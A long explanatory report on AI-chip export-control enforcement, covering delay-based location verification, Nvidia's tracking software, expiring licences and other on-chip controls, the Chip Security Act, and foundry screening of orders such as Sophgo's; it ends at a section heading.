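A valid signature shows which chip replied but not where it was. An owner in Malaysia could pass the challenge over a network to a chip in China, and the signature that came back would still be valid. The verifier has to time the reply to detect this.

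### What a short delay proves

Location verification by delay uses landmark servers, which are trusted computers at known locations. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond. The challenge has to reach the chip and the signature has to come back, so the chip can be no farther away than light could travel in half the time:

greatest distance = 200 km × (round trip in milliseconds ÷ 2)

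A round trip of 2 milliseconds puts the chip within 200 km of the landmark server. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a chip there cannot answer a server in Singapore in less than 26 milliseconds. If the reply arrives in 10 milliseconds, the chip is not in Shenzhen, regardless of the owner's paperwork.

Radio signals travel at about 300 km per millisecond, faster than signals in fibre. A verifier who wanted a limit that no network could beat would use that speed, which lowers the minimum for Shenzhen to about 17 milliseconds.

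A long delay alone does not show that a chip is far away. If a reply reaches Singapore after 40 milliseconds, the chip could be in Shenzhen, or it could be across the strait in Johor, Malaysia, on a congested line or one that runs through Tokyo. Faults and detours only add time, so the verifier should repeat the challenge and keep the shortest result. The chip also needs time to compute its signature, and each millisecond of that adds 100 km to the radius of the possible area unless the verifier can safely subtract it.

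The usefulness of the method depends on geography. The table gives rough straight-line distances and the round trip that light in fibre would need.

| Landmark server | Nearest place to rule out | Distance | Reply must arrive within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Hainan island | 2,000 km | 20 ms |
| Bangkok | Yunnan border | 800 km | 8 ms |
| Taipei | Fujian coast | 180 km | 1.8 ms |
| Hong Kong | Shenzhen | 30 km | 0.3 ms |

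A data centre that really is in Singapore or Johor can easily meet a 20-millisecond limit. In Taiwan, the landmark server would have to be close to the data centre and on a good connection. In Hong Kong, the method is nearly useless because ordinary network delays are longer than the difference it has to detect. For example, timing could not show whether ByteDance or Tencent had moved licensed H200s from Hong Kong, where the chips are reportedly kept, to mainland China.

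### Bounds and estimates

With several landmark servers, a verifier can estimate a chip's location as well as rule places out. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes how the verifier converts each delay into a distance and looks for the point that best fits all the distances. It cites one method that uses trigonometry to find the greatest possible error in each direction, and another that searches step by step for the most likely point.

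*BFT-PoLoc* (2024) located internet addresses to within 100 km over a large part of the area it tested, using a method designed to tolerate some dishonest participants. That is accurate enough to tell Malaysia from China. But the paper did not test AI chips, and the owner of an internet address usually gains less by hiding its location than a smuggler would by hiding a chip's. In a 2026 test on an AI chip, public network probes placed a B200 server within 44 km of its claimed data centre and ruled out all 11 decoy sites.

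An estimate of a chip's location is also easier to distort than an upper bound on its distance from a server. To turn delays into distances, the verifier must assume a normal network speed, and the chip's owner may control part of the network. Export officials seldom need the estimate, because one fast, properly signed reply to a landmark server in a permitted country is enough to show that the chip is not in China.

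### The prototype and Nvidia's software

Developers have demonstrated a prototype of delay-based verification on H100s. Avellar and Grunewald describe it as rudimentary and give no accuracy figure. The prototype shows that the method can run on existing chips, which matters because the H100 has been on sale for years, but not how well it would work on tens of thousands of chips whose owners wanted to defeat it.

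Nvidia has developed its own version, Fleet Intelligence, which it announced in December 2025. The software lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres. It could indicate which country a chip is in, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). Nvidia confirmed this to Reuters but would not say whether the technology could prevent smuggling. The financial news site Parameter reports that the software measures delays between the chips and Nvidia-controlled servers, and combines them with cryptographically protected data from the chips. Nvidia planned to offer the location feature first on its Blackwell chips.

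Customers could choose whether to install Fleet Intelligence. It runs as a program on their machines and shows locations on a dashboard, and Nvidia cannot use it to interfere with the chips, Parameter reports. Those features suit a management tool, but a smuggler would not install it. Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 that overseas buyers must run tracking software, which formally removes that choice. But a contract binds only the buyer who signs it, and in the documented cases the chips had usually changed owners by the time they reached China.

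Verifying chips' locations would cost little. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million to develop the firmware and between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year to run a network of landmark servers. At the EarthMade price, $12.5 million would buy about 45 AI servers. The estimates leave out following up on chips that do not respond, which could easily cost more than running the landmark servers.

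### How the check can fail

An owner who controls the network can slow a reply down or, with a better connection, speed it up. Avellar and Grunewald treat both as ways to disguise a location. Slowing a reply down only prevents the owner from proving that the chip is nearby, but speeding it up is more serious because it can fool a verifier who bases the time limit on ordinary internet speeds. No connection is faster than light, so a limit based on a speed close to that of light would leave little room for this, but it would also fail some honest owners with poor connections. Avellar and Grunewald therefore recommend dense networks of landmark servers near high-risk countries, which let honest owners pass a strict test.

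Stolen keys are a greater danger, because the rest of the method assumes that only the chip can sign. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call protecting the private key the main security issue. Anyone who extracted it could sign in the chip's place from another location. Scher and Thiergart were considering governments as opponents, which have far more money and skill than a reseller like Hsu. A large buyer in China might still be able to hire that skill, and unlike a remote hacker, it would have unlimited physical access to the chip.

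If every chip has its own key, a smuggler has to steal a separate key for each chip. EarthMade's alleged exports would have required about 8,600 thefts. This is a strong defence if each theft takes a laboratory several days, but a flaw that exposed keys in bulk would make it weak. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026) proposes supplementing keys by recognising each chip from tiny physical differences in how it runs, which does not depend on a stored key. The value of this method would depend on how hard it is for an owner to imitate another chip's differences.

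Someone could also take over a landmark server and falsify its measurements. Since a single fast reply is enough to clear a chip, one compromised server could clear many chips. A verifier can reduce this risk by requiring fast replies to two servers under separate control, though this requires more servers. If Nvidia ran every server, officials would be relying on a company that profits from the sales being checked.

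A chip sends nothing while it is in a crate, on an aircraft or switched off. Most of the diversion in the court cases took place at this stage, between the sale and the first installation.

### What it would have caught

At Company-1, the useful evidence would have been the servers' failure to reply. The buyer could have explained this by saying that they were still waiting for a data centre, so the check would have needed a deadline for the first reply. If the deadline had been 60 days after delivery, servers that left for China by mid-May 2025 would have been overdue by mid-July. Supermicro would have known they were overdue before its August audit, and the Commerce Department would have known five months before its December visit.

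Checking once would not be enough, because a buyer could install the servers, pass the check and sell them the following week. Chips would have to pass regular checks for as long as the rules applied to them.

Nvidia could have compared its records of sales to Megaspeed with the chips that had replied and listed the missing ones by serial number. A deadline for replies would have required Megaspeed to switch on the servers in its unopened boxes or explain why it could not.

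The method would also have exposed shipments to freight forwarders, such as those alleged in the ALX case. A forwarder has nowhere to run an AI server, so the chips sent there would never have replied from the declared destination.

Hao Global is a harder case because Hsu bought his boards inside the United States. If boards had to respond to location checks only after a declared export, nobody would have expected a response from the ones that allegedly left the country as "adapters". If the requirement had started at the sale, the boards would have failed to respond from the American data centre where they were supposedly located.

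Location verification would not have flagged the rentals. The chips that Tencent reportedly uses near Osaka would reply promptly to a server in Osaka, correctly confirming their location, and attestation identifies the chip but not its user. The same applies to servers that a Chinese company's subsidiary runs in Malaysia, even though selling it the chips required a licence. Huawei built its own processors around TSMC's dies, and it has no reason to make them answer an American server.

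The restricted chips already in China would also be mostly out of reach, because their owners can decline to install new firmware and Nvidia has no contract with them. Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled through 2025, which is roughly the stock that the method would miss.

### When a chip stops answering

Chips can stop responding for ordinary reasons, such as a failed connection, a server move, or a breakdown that sends the chip back for repair. The more common these reasons are, the less suspicious an official should be when a chip stops responding.

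Suppose that an exporter has sold 10,000 chips and that smugglers have taken 300 of them, none of which answers. Suppose also that 5% of the other 9,700 are silent on any given day for innocent reasons, which is 485 chips. A silent chip is then more likely to be innocent than not:

300 ÷ (300 + 485) ≈ 38%

Now the exporter tells the owners and gives them two weeks. If nine in ten of the innocent chips come back, about 49 remain:

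300 ÷ (300 + 49) ≈ 86%

The grace period clears most cases with only an email, leaving a list short enough for BIS to investigate.

After the grace period, BIS could reasonably ask for physical evidence that the owner still has the chips, since paperwork would not be enough. It could request a sample of the silent chips at an embassy, under the random-return scheme, or send an inspector to see them switched on. Meanwhile, it could stop new sales to the buyer. Patterns should count for more than single failures: ten silent chips scattered through a large data centre look like breakdowns, but a whole delivery that has never replied looks like the Company-1 case. Whether the chips should stop working is a separate and much more disputed question.

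A list of unresponsive chips would also be a legal red flag for the seller, even a manufacturer several resales away from the buyer, and the ban on self-blinding would prevent the seller from ignoring it. Sellers therefore have some reason to prefer a voluntary system that reports only to customers.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress has been considering a location requirement since 2025. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who designed computer chips as a scientist, first proposed rules to track chips and to prevent unlicensed ones from starting up, Reuters reported. Senator Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Intelligence Committee, introduced the *Chip Security Act* in the Senate on 8 May 2025. A week later, Foster joined Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, in sponsoring the House version.

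The requirement has become looser since then. A draft that Huizenga prepared in August 2025 for the previous year's defence bill, published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2025), would have obliged the Commerce Department to require a mechanism "that permits location verification". The text he offered for the current defence bill, U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), calls instead for a mechanism that can reliably verify whether a chip has gone illegally to a "destination of concern". Four kinds would qualify:

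- periodic audits or inventories at the end user's approved site
- periodic "attestations" by an American-headquartered company, or another that Commerce considers reliable, that it can account for all the chips
- timed replies to a trusted landmark server, through secure software or firmware
- any other method that Commerce finds can show with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip

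Under the bill, an attestation is a company's statement rather than a cryptographic proof. The Commerce Department would accept one from an American company only if the company kept continuous control of the chips, including their repair and disposal. The department could also set different requirements for different regions and companies. It could therefore carry out the law without using signal timing to locate any chips.

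Commerce would have 210 days to report to Congress, 270 days to propose regulations and one year to make them final. If the text became law in late December 2026, exporters would have to comply by December 2027. The department could add stronger mechanisms after a further study due within two years.

Several provisions limit what the law could do about the cases. It would not apply to chips inside the United States, so it would not have covered Hsu's purchases. A "destination of concern" means a country under an American arms embargo, or another that Commerce names, so the law's coverage depends on where a chip is, not who owns it. Commerce could keep a register of each exported chip's location and end user, but would not have to. It could also waive the requirements if they put American companies at an undue disadvantage against foreign chips, after giving Congress 30 days' notice and a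 quantitative justification.

The amendment also states that nothing in it directs Commerce to require any physical change to the hardware, a kill switch, or a function that disables a chip outside an approved area. This is weaker than the ban in an earlier draft. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, that draft prohibited features that could degrade a chip's cybersecurity or disable it without due process.

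The version of the bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026 called for a final rule that "includes" a duty to tell BIS whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be (quoted in Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). The June amendment also made this duty optional by changing "includes" to "may include". Without the duty, a company could compile a list of chips whose location wasn't confirmed, and BIS might never see it.

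The committee vote on the Chip Security Act was 42 to 0 (The Lobby News, *Chip Security Act*). The House passed its defence bill on 22 July 2026 (Ripon Advance, *LaHood's priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA*, 2026), but amendments offered to a bill are not always adopted, and the chip measures were still under negotiation in the autumn. By November, the Act was one of three chip-security bills that senators were considering for their defence bill. Tim Scott backed the chip measures for the first time on 3 December, the day his Senate Banking Committee questioned Jensen Huang (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026), but Congress had not yet settled the final text.

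### Whether the technology is ready

The Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives said something different in private technical discussions, where their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). Foster sponsored the bill and has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not answer requests to confirm his account. Nvidia's announcement of its own location software, three months before the association objected, is better evidence on feasibility than either statement.

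The more serious part of the objection is that the technology is "untested." Trade associations want it "validated at a global deployment scale" before any law requires it. CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, calls this a Catch-22, since nobody can validate a system at global scale without first deploying it. The group also points out that Nvidia's chips already transmit data on temperature and power consumption, so a location reply would add little. Both points are fair, but neither addresses the harder test of whether the system holds up when owners attack it. Commerce could find out by paying outside experts to try to fool the system during the year before the rule took effect.

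Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a commentary for the conservative Heritage Foundation, argues for verifying chips' location on the grounds that they are the most strategically important American technology and "we have no idea where they go." Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that BIS lacks the resources to trace chips itself. An automatic check would help because its cost hardly rises with the number of chips.

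Opponents also raise concerns about competitiveness. Tiahrt (2026) argues in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, a column on the defence bill, that Congress should protect American technology without harming the AI chip industry. A foreign buyer may well dislike a chip that reports to servers run by an American company, and may choose a Chinese one where it can. Direct cost is a weaker objection. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the bill would cost the government $12 million through 2031, all of it to pay the equivalent of ten additional BIS staff. The office expects the cost to private companies to stay below the legal threshold of $214 million a year, but it counts only the cost of supplying information. Conditions attached to an export licence do not count as mandates under the budget rules, so the estimate leaves out whatever chip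 makers would spend on the mechanisms themselves.

Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, makes the opposite objection, that the bill is too slow and too weak. The first deadline was 180 days in the May 2025 version and is now a year, and stronger mechanisms might not become mandatory for about four years. Inspections need only be "periodic", which would let a dishonest owner prepare for them. The Supermicro case supports this last criticism, since the defendants allegedly had time to stage the warehouse before both visits.

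The sponsors answer most of the industry's complaints by pointing to the Act's flexibility. CAIS Action Fund notes that on-site audits would remain available for data centres with no outside connection, which cannot give timed replies. But if Commerce allowed audits everywhere, exporters could meet the law with the kind of inspection that failed at Company-1. The Act leaves this choice to Commerce, so its benefit depends largely on whether the department requires timed replies from connected data centres in places such as Malaysia and Thailand, and allows audits only at sites that cannot give them.

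## Chips that limit how they are used

A chip that fails a location check keeps working, so the check can only alert officials to a problem. Engineers have proposed functions that would also control what a chip does after its sale. A chip might require its owner to keep renewing a licence, link to only a few other chips, sign a record of its work, or run under a secured processor that enforces agreed rules. Most of these functions are far from ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 hardware controls and puts most of the ones described here in the bottom two of its four categories, "requires R&D" and "speculative".

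### Licences that expire

An expiring licence works much like a prepaid electricity meter:

1. The chip generates a new random number, and its owner sends the number to whoever issues licences, such as the manufacturer or a regulator.
2. If the issuer approves, it signs the number with a secret key.
3. The chip checks the signature against a public key fixed in its circuits and adds to its allowance of work.
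4. The allowance shrinks as the chip computes. When it runs out, the chip stops or slows down until the owner obtains another licence.

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that an expiring licence is the only reliable form of remote off-switch. The owner controls which messages reach the chip and could block a command to stop, but gains nothing by blocking a licence that the chip needs to keep running.

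Ansari describes a scheme from RAND researchers that would cut a chip's performance to 1% of its normal level when its licence expires. An H200 would drop from 989.5 teraflops to about 10. The researchers compared this to Intel On Demand, a commercial product that already uses licences to unlock processor features, though not for export control.

The quickest way to add usage limits would be a firmware update. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) estimates that existing chips could support licences within a year if they accept only firmware signed by the maker, block a return to older versions, and have secure memory that keeps its contents when the power is off. These features are fairly common, and the H100 already checks for signed firmware. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) warns that an attacker with physical access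 can sometimes get unauthorised firmware past such a check. The 2024 design relies on these attacks being expensive and hard to repeat on thousands of chips.

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes a stronger version for future chips. Thousands of small "security blocks" would each control a piece of essential circuitry, so an attacker would have to defeat them throughout the chip. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors:

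10,000 blocks × 40,000 transistors = 400 million transistors

That is 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an H100.

### What a licence would do to a smuggled chip

Suppose that a server is useful for five years and its licence lasts three months. If the issuer refuses the first renewal, a buyer in China gets 5% of the server's useful life. A $280,000 server would then be worth about $14,000 to that buyer, so few people would smuggle one.

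An issuer can refuse to renew a diverted server's licence only if it knows the server is missing. In the Company-1 case, the registered owner could have requested renewals in its own name, using the same documents that allegedly satisfied Supermicro's staff, and passed the licences on with the servers. Any mistake in the customer check therefore carries over to the licence.

Repeated renewals help only if each one involves a fresh check, because an issuer that accepts a forged lease in March will probably accept it again in June. If every renewal had an independent one-in-five chance of exposing a diverted server, the server would run for about 15 months on average, a quarter of its useful life.

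Petrie and Aarne suggest issuing licences only after auditors have received evidence that the owner is following the rules. For diversion, the obvious evidence is a timed reply from the chip to a landmark server. Because a chip would be of little use in China without a renewed licence, officials would not have to work out why it had not replied, as they would with location verification alone.

Under this approach, mistakes would shut down honest customers' chips. In the earlier example of 10,000 chips, the 49 that belong to honest customers but were still not reporting after the grace period would stop working unless the issuer allowed more time or accepted other proof. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) proposes slowing chips gradually instead of turning them on or off, which would make such errors less harmful.

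Like location checks, licences would have affected Hsu's boards only if they were also required for chips sold inside the United States. American data centres would then have to renew their licences on the same cycle. Licences would not have affected the dies that TSMC made for Sophgo.

### Limits on linking chips

Training a large model requires many chips to exchange updates constantly, while using a finished model to produce text requires much less traffic between groups of chips. A limit on outside connections could therefore block large training runs while allowing other work. According to Ansari, BIS once asked for comments on restricting traffic outside an approved group of chips to under 1 gigabyte a second. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to one another and a slow link to everything else.

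A rough calculation shows why this could work. Training a model with 100 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, requires exchanging about 200 gigabytes of updates at each step if every update takes two bytes. Over a shared link of 1 gigabyte a second, that takes more than three minutes. Sending a million words of text, about 6 megabytes, over the same link takes less than a hundredth of a second.

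No chip on sale has usage limits for export control. Scher and Thiergart think existing technology would need only minor changes to provide them, but their version also depends on physical access to the data centre and monitoring of it. Officials have neither in a Chinese data centre with smuggled servers, so the limits would have to be inside the chip.

Even then, the limit would do little to restrict small buyers. A group of 128 chips is 16 servers, worth about $4.5 million at the EarthMade price, and C4ADS traced only 56 restricted chips to Chinese universities and institutes. The limit would matter more to a company like INF Tech, whose 2,300 chips in Jakarta would be split into 18 separate groups, though INF Tech could still run finished models on all of its chips.

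Ansari notes that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on computers spread across continents, using ordinary internet connections. These models are small by current standards, but further progress in this kind of training would force regulators to tighten the limit. Nobody has published an analysis of which limit would stop the largest training runs and still permit ordinary scientific computing.

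### Signed records of work

A chip could also record what it has done and sign the record with its secret key. Petrie and colleagues call these records "receipts". If three chips each perform some of the operations behind a result, a higher-level receipt could give the total number of operations, or show only that the total was below a limit, without revealing the owner's data or methods.

Receipts can also help rule out hidden training runs. A cluster of 1,000 chips has 720,000 chip-hours available in 30 days. If receipts account for 700,000 of them, including idle time, the other 20,000 are equivalent to the whole cluster running for 20 hours, which is too little to hide a training run of several weeks across the whole cluster.

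Some of the technology for these chips already exists. The H100 counts its operations, memory traffic and power use, but the counters were meant for debugging, and Ansari considers them a weak basis for controls on a dishonest owner. According to Petrie and Aarne, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab are developing software that uses the protected computing areas in current processors to document how a model was trained. Purely mathematical proofs would not need special hardware, but IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* calls them "egregiously expensive" for AI.

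Receipts would not expose smuggled chips, because their owners would not send any. They are more useful for rentals, especially for the exception that BIS made for recommender systems. Ansari reports that classifiers have identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, but nobody has systematically tested them against customers who disguise their work. Classifiers would not settle ByteDance's case, because training a recommender system is also AI training. A receipt that described the model's structure and identified its training data would be better evidence, but no chip can produce one yet.

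### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

The most ambitious proposal, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG), would combine all these functions. Petrie and colleagues describe a "guarantee processor" that sits beside the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure and handles all data going in and out. It could sign receipts, check licences and block work that breaks the rules. If anyone opened the enclosure, a separate mechanism would erase the secret keys and could permanently disable the chip. Signed updates could change the rules, and the processor could stop the chip if the owner went too long without installing one, for example three months.

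Nobody has built a complete system. Researchers have prototyped two parts of it:

- a device that monitors a chip from outside by measuring its power
- a test of an AI model that hides the model from the tester and the test questions from the developer

A version that could be ready sooner might replace the network card that connects the chips to the rest of the data centre. In November 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years, then fit it to existing chips. Two years later, there is no public sign of such a product.

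The enclosure would make diversion harder mainly by protecting the keys that licences and location checks rely on. It would not correct a false customer record, so if a regulator approved a front company, the guarantee processor would enforce the rules for the wrong customer.

### What a cloud operator must add

Rented chips are where they should be and may be doing permitted work, so the concern is who benefits from it. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that flexHEG could not establish this. It also could not distinguish customers who search for software flaws to repair them from those who search to exploit them.

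Linking a job to a company takes three records. The chips can sign a statement that 800 of them ran a certain job, the operator has to record which account ordered it, and a customer check has to establish who owns the account. Better hardware strengthens only the first record. If Tencent had used a front company for its access near Osaka, the job would have been attributed to the front company even with a perfect signed statement from the chips.

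Avellar and Grunewald propose that large cloud customers declare their business and intended use, and that accredited auditors with local expertise check the answers against official records. The operator would report each customer's computing work twice a year and check that the customers' totals add up to all the hours it billed. Signed records of chip use would strengthen that check. For example, if an operator had 15,000 chips and declared customers for 9,000, but the records showed all 15,000 in use, 6,000 would be unaccounted for.

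An operator can track a customer's use without reading its data or code. Ansari describes a proposal for warnings at set fractions of a legal threshold. Under the November 2026 rule, a warning at 80% of the threshold would come at about 606 H200s, giving the operator time to check who owns the customer before needing a licence. Small customers would receive less scrutiny, though Avellar and Grunewald caution that some of the most worrying uses, such as weapons development, may not need much computing power.

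Nvidia's new tracking requirement applies to "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mostly rent out AI chips) outside the United States. The tracking software, Fleet Intelligence, covered more than 100,000 chips when Nvidia announced the requirement. Nvidia also said it was applying the new remote access rules worldwide. It did not announce any function that would limit how a chip is used.

### The dispute over kill switches and back doors

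Nvidia has firmly opposed such functions. After the Trump administration allowed exports of the H20 to resume in July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company to explain whether the chip contained a back door, a hidden means of access. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* reported that the regulators were concerned about "tracking and positioning". The summons does not show that the chip had a back door, and Nvidia denied that it did.

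The following month Nvidia published a fuller reply in English and Chinese. PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor* identifies the author as David Reber Jr., the company's chief security officer. In CPO Magazine's view, the post was aimed at least as much at American lawmakers, who were then considering tracking requirements.

In NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Reber argued that a built-in control creates a single point of failure that hackers would target. He cited the Clipper Chip as a precedent. This American encryption chip from 1993 gave the government a way to read users' messages, but researchers found serious flaws in it and users distrusted it. Reber compared a hardwired kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake, but he accepted optional software that customers control.

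Part of this argument concerns secret controls, but an expiring licence could be public, with its terms in the sales contract. Unlike the Clipper Chip, the licence would not need to give anyone access to the customer's data. Anyone who stole the issuer's signing key could defeat the control by approving unauthorised chips, but could not use the key to send a stop command.

The objection about a single point of failure is stronger. If a cyberattack or political dispute stopped the issuer from renewing licences, every chip that depended on them would eventually stop working. Longer licences would give owners more time to respond, but would also let smuggled chips run longer. Petrie and colleagues suggest always allowing some basic uses, such as work on small clusters. That would protect a hospital or university better than a large data centre, but smugglers could still sell usable chips to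 small buyers.

Foreign governments would also have to trust whoever issued the licences. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, take the fear of back doors seriously, noting speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. They suggest publishing the design, developing it jointly, or having rival blocs each supply a processor and locking the device if the processors' results differ. These remedies suit a treaty between equals, but under American export controls the US government would decide whose licences to renew. A Malaysian data centre would therefore depend on American policy for as long as it used the chips. Ansari expects many states to find such leverage unacceptable.

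### Lost sales and chips already sold

Nvidia could lose customers to Chinese chip makers if its products needed periodic American approval. In the H20 dispute, Chinese regulators objected to a function that Nvidia said did not exist, which makes this risk credible. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* argues, however, that such licences might let manufacturers sell chips that the export rules would otherwise block. BIS could, for example, approve a risky buyer in Malaysia on condition that the licences on its chips be renewed regularly. Buyers who could get chips without that condition would probably prefer them, so the benefit would be limited to buyers who would otherwise be refused.

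Chips already sold are a harder problem. Owners of smuggled servers could refuse a firmware licence as easily as a location update, and new hardware would take years to replace the old. Petrie and Aarne allow one to four years for manufacturers to add the functions to all leading designs, and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to stop being useful for developing the most advanced AI:

1 + 2.7 = 3.7 years

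4 + 3.9 = 7.9 years

If manufacturers started in January 2027, the change would be complete between late 2030 and late 2034. Research institutes and other small users could keep running the older chips for longer.

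## Screening of orders at the foundry

On-chip licences and location checks would not have affected the dies that TSMC made for Sophgo, but a foundry can refuse to make a chip. BIS (2025) gave foundries a reason to do so in its rule of 16 January 2025. Foundries previously looked for signs that a customer's chip was controlled. They must now assume that any advanced chip is controlled, and they can ship it without a licence only if a source that BIS trusts shows otherwise.

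The presumption reverses the incentive that weakened the checks in the smuggling cases. A server maker could keep an order by not asking awkward questions, but a foundry needs the answers to rebut the presumption.

### What the rule presumes, and how to rebut it

The presumption covers logic chips, which process data rather than store it, made at the "16/14 nanometre node" or a more advanced one. A node is a generation of manufacturing technology, and smaller numbers mean newer generations. BIS chose this test because a foundry always knows which process it is using, while a customer can lie about a chip's performance.

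A foundry or packaging company can rebut the presumption in any of these ways:

- The chip's designer is on a BIS list of approved designers, or has the looser status of "authorised" designer, and supplies a datasheet showing that the chip is below the performance thresholds.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the arms-embargoed D:5 countries, and attests that the finished processor has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
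- An outsourced packaging company (OSAT) on another BIS list packages the chip and attests to the same thing.

The transistor limit applies to the whole package, so the packager must add up the transistors on all the advanced logic dies inside it. For processors without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029.

BIS listed 33 approved designers, including Nvidia, Apple and Boeing, and 24 approved packaging companies, including TSMC. At first, a designer could also become authorised if it had its headquarters in Taiwan or one of a group of mostly allied countries, had no parent in a D:5 country or Macau, and agreed to give the foundry information for BIS. Since 13 April 2026, it must also have applied to join the approved list, and its authorised status ends 180 days after it applies.

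Foundries report to BIS every quarter on their authorised designers. Each report gives the designer's name and address, the products and quantities sold, and the answers to a 21-question know-your-customer form. The form asks, for example, whether the order is too large for a company of that size, whether the company's managers overlap with those of a blacklisted firm, and whether payments come from uninvolved companies in other countries. The foundry must resolve any "yes" before it goes ahead.

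Hao Global, the shell company that bought from Lenovo, would have failed the question about size.

### Sophgo's order under the rule

The foundry estimates a die's transistor count by multiplying its area by the density of the manufacturing process. Nvidia's A100, which TSMC also made at 7 nanometres, gives a realistic density, with 54.2 billion transistors on 826 square millimetres:

54.2 billion ÷ 826 ≈ 65.6 million per square millimetre

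The main die in Huawei's Ascend 910C measures about 665 square millimetres:

665 × 65.6 million ≈ 44 billion transistors

This transistor count is almost 50% over the limit. The official count would probably be higher, because BIS defines density as the number of transistors a process can fit into a square millimetre, not the number a particular design uses. TSMC's 7-nanometre process can fit about 90 million, which would give the die 60 billion transistors. The die would pass only if the density were below about 45 million per square millimetre.

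A processor with one of these dies would have had fewer than 50 billion transistors at the A100's density, which is below the number in the 2023 red flag. BIS acknowledged in the new rule that chips below that number could exceed the performance thresholds, and that the red flag gave foundries no guidance on them.

If Sophgo placed its order today, it would go through these steps:

1. TSMC sees that the chip is a 7-nanometre logic chip, so the presumption applies.
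2. Sophgo is not an approved designer, and as a Chinese company it cannot become approved or authorised. Its datasheet therefore does not count.
3. If TSMC packages the chip, it finds at least 44 billion transistors and cannot attest that there are fewer than 30 billion.
4. If an approved packaging company does the work, it reaches the same result. If the dies go to an unlisted packager, nobody can make the attestation.
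5. TSMC must apply for a licence to supply a powerful AI chip to a Chinese company, which BIS would be very likely to refuse.

Sophgo was an easy case, however, because it was openly Chinese. A stand-in headquartered in Japan with no visible Chinese parent could have become authorised in 2025 just by agreeing to the reporting, and its own datasheet would have been enough to rebut the presumption. The only remaining checks would have been the customer form and the quarterly report.

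A foundry that ships dies on the first day of a quarter doesn't have to include them in those reports until about four months later. If TSMC delivered 2.9 million dies to Sophgo at an even pace over the 22 months to October 2024, it shipped about 130,000 a month, so more than 500,000 could have left before BIS received the first report.

The requirement to apply for approval, in force since April 2026, is a better safeguard. A committee of several government agencies reviews each applicant's ownership, compliance record and business relationships, and can ask for a site visit. A stand-in could still place orders while the committee considered its application, but for no more than 180 days.

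### Smaller dies, dishonest packagers and approved designers

A designer could divide a large chip into smaller dies, each below the limit, and have them joined later. The rule covers this case by counting the transistors in the finished package. Two half-size Ascend dies in one package would count as one full-size die, and if they went to an unlisted packager, the presumption would still apply.

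The transistor limit is less effective against a small chip that stays in its own package. A die with a third of the Ascend die's area and performance would have between 15 and 20 billion transistors, far below the limit. But its total processing performance (TPP) would be about 2,080 and its performance density would still be 9.4, so it would be controlled under the test for small, dense processors. BIS considered it "very unlikely" that a chip below the limit would be an advanced AI chip. That is true of most chips, but an AI chip designed to be small could be an exception. The licence requirement would still apply, but the foundry would no longer have an automatic reason to ask about the chip.

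A dishonest packager is hard for the foundry to detect. It could attest that it puts one die in each processor but put in two, and the foundry would never see the finished product. The safeguard is the packager's reputation with BIS, which chose the 24 companies on its list of approved packagers after checking open sources and government information. Companies that apply to join the list must also agree to let American officials inspect them.

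An auditor could test the attestation by comparing the number of dies shipped with the number of processors delivered. If a foundry shipped 100,000 dies and the packager delivered 50,000 working processors, either half the dies failed or each processor contains two. The rule does not require this comparison, although the foundry has one figure and the packager has the other.

An approved designer could also place an order on behalf of another firm. Some approved companies, such as Broadcom and Marvell, regularly design custom chips for customers. The foundry can rely on an approved designer's datasheet and doesn't have to file quarterly reports on that designer, so BIS learns less about these orders than about a little-known start-up's. The presumption applies only to foundries and packagers, so once the designer has the chips, it has an exporter's ordinary duties and must check its own customer.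 Those checks have the same weaknesses that Hsu exploited at Lenovo.

However, the designer would risk much more than a small reseller. BIS can remove it from the list, after which it would need another way to rebut the presumption for every advanced chip it makes. A company that depends on TSMC for most of its products has a strong reason to investigate a new customer with an unusual AI design.

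### The dispute over whether the rule was in force

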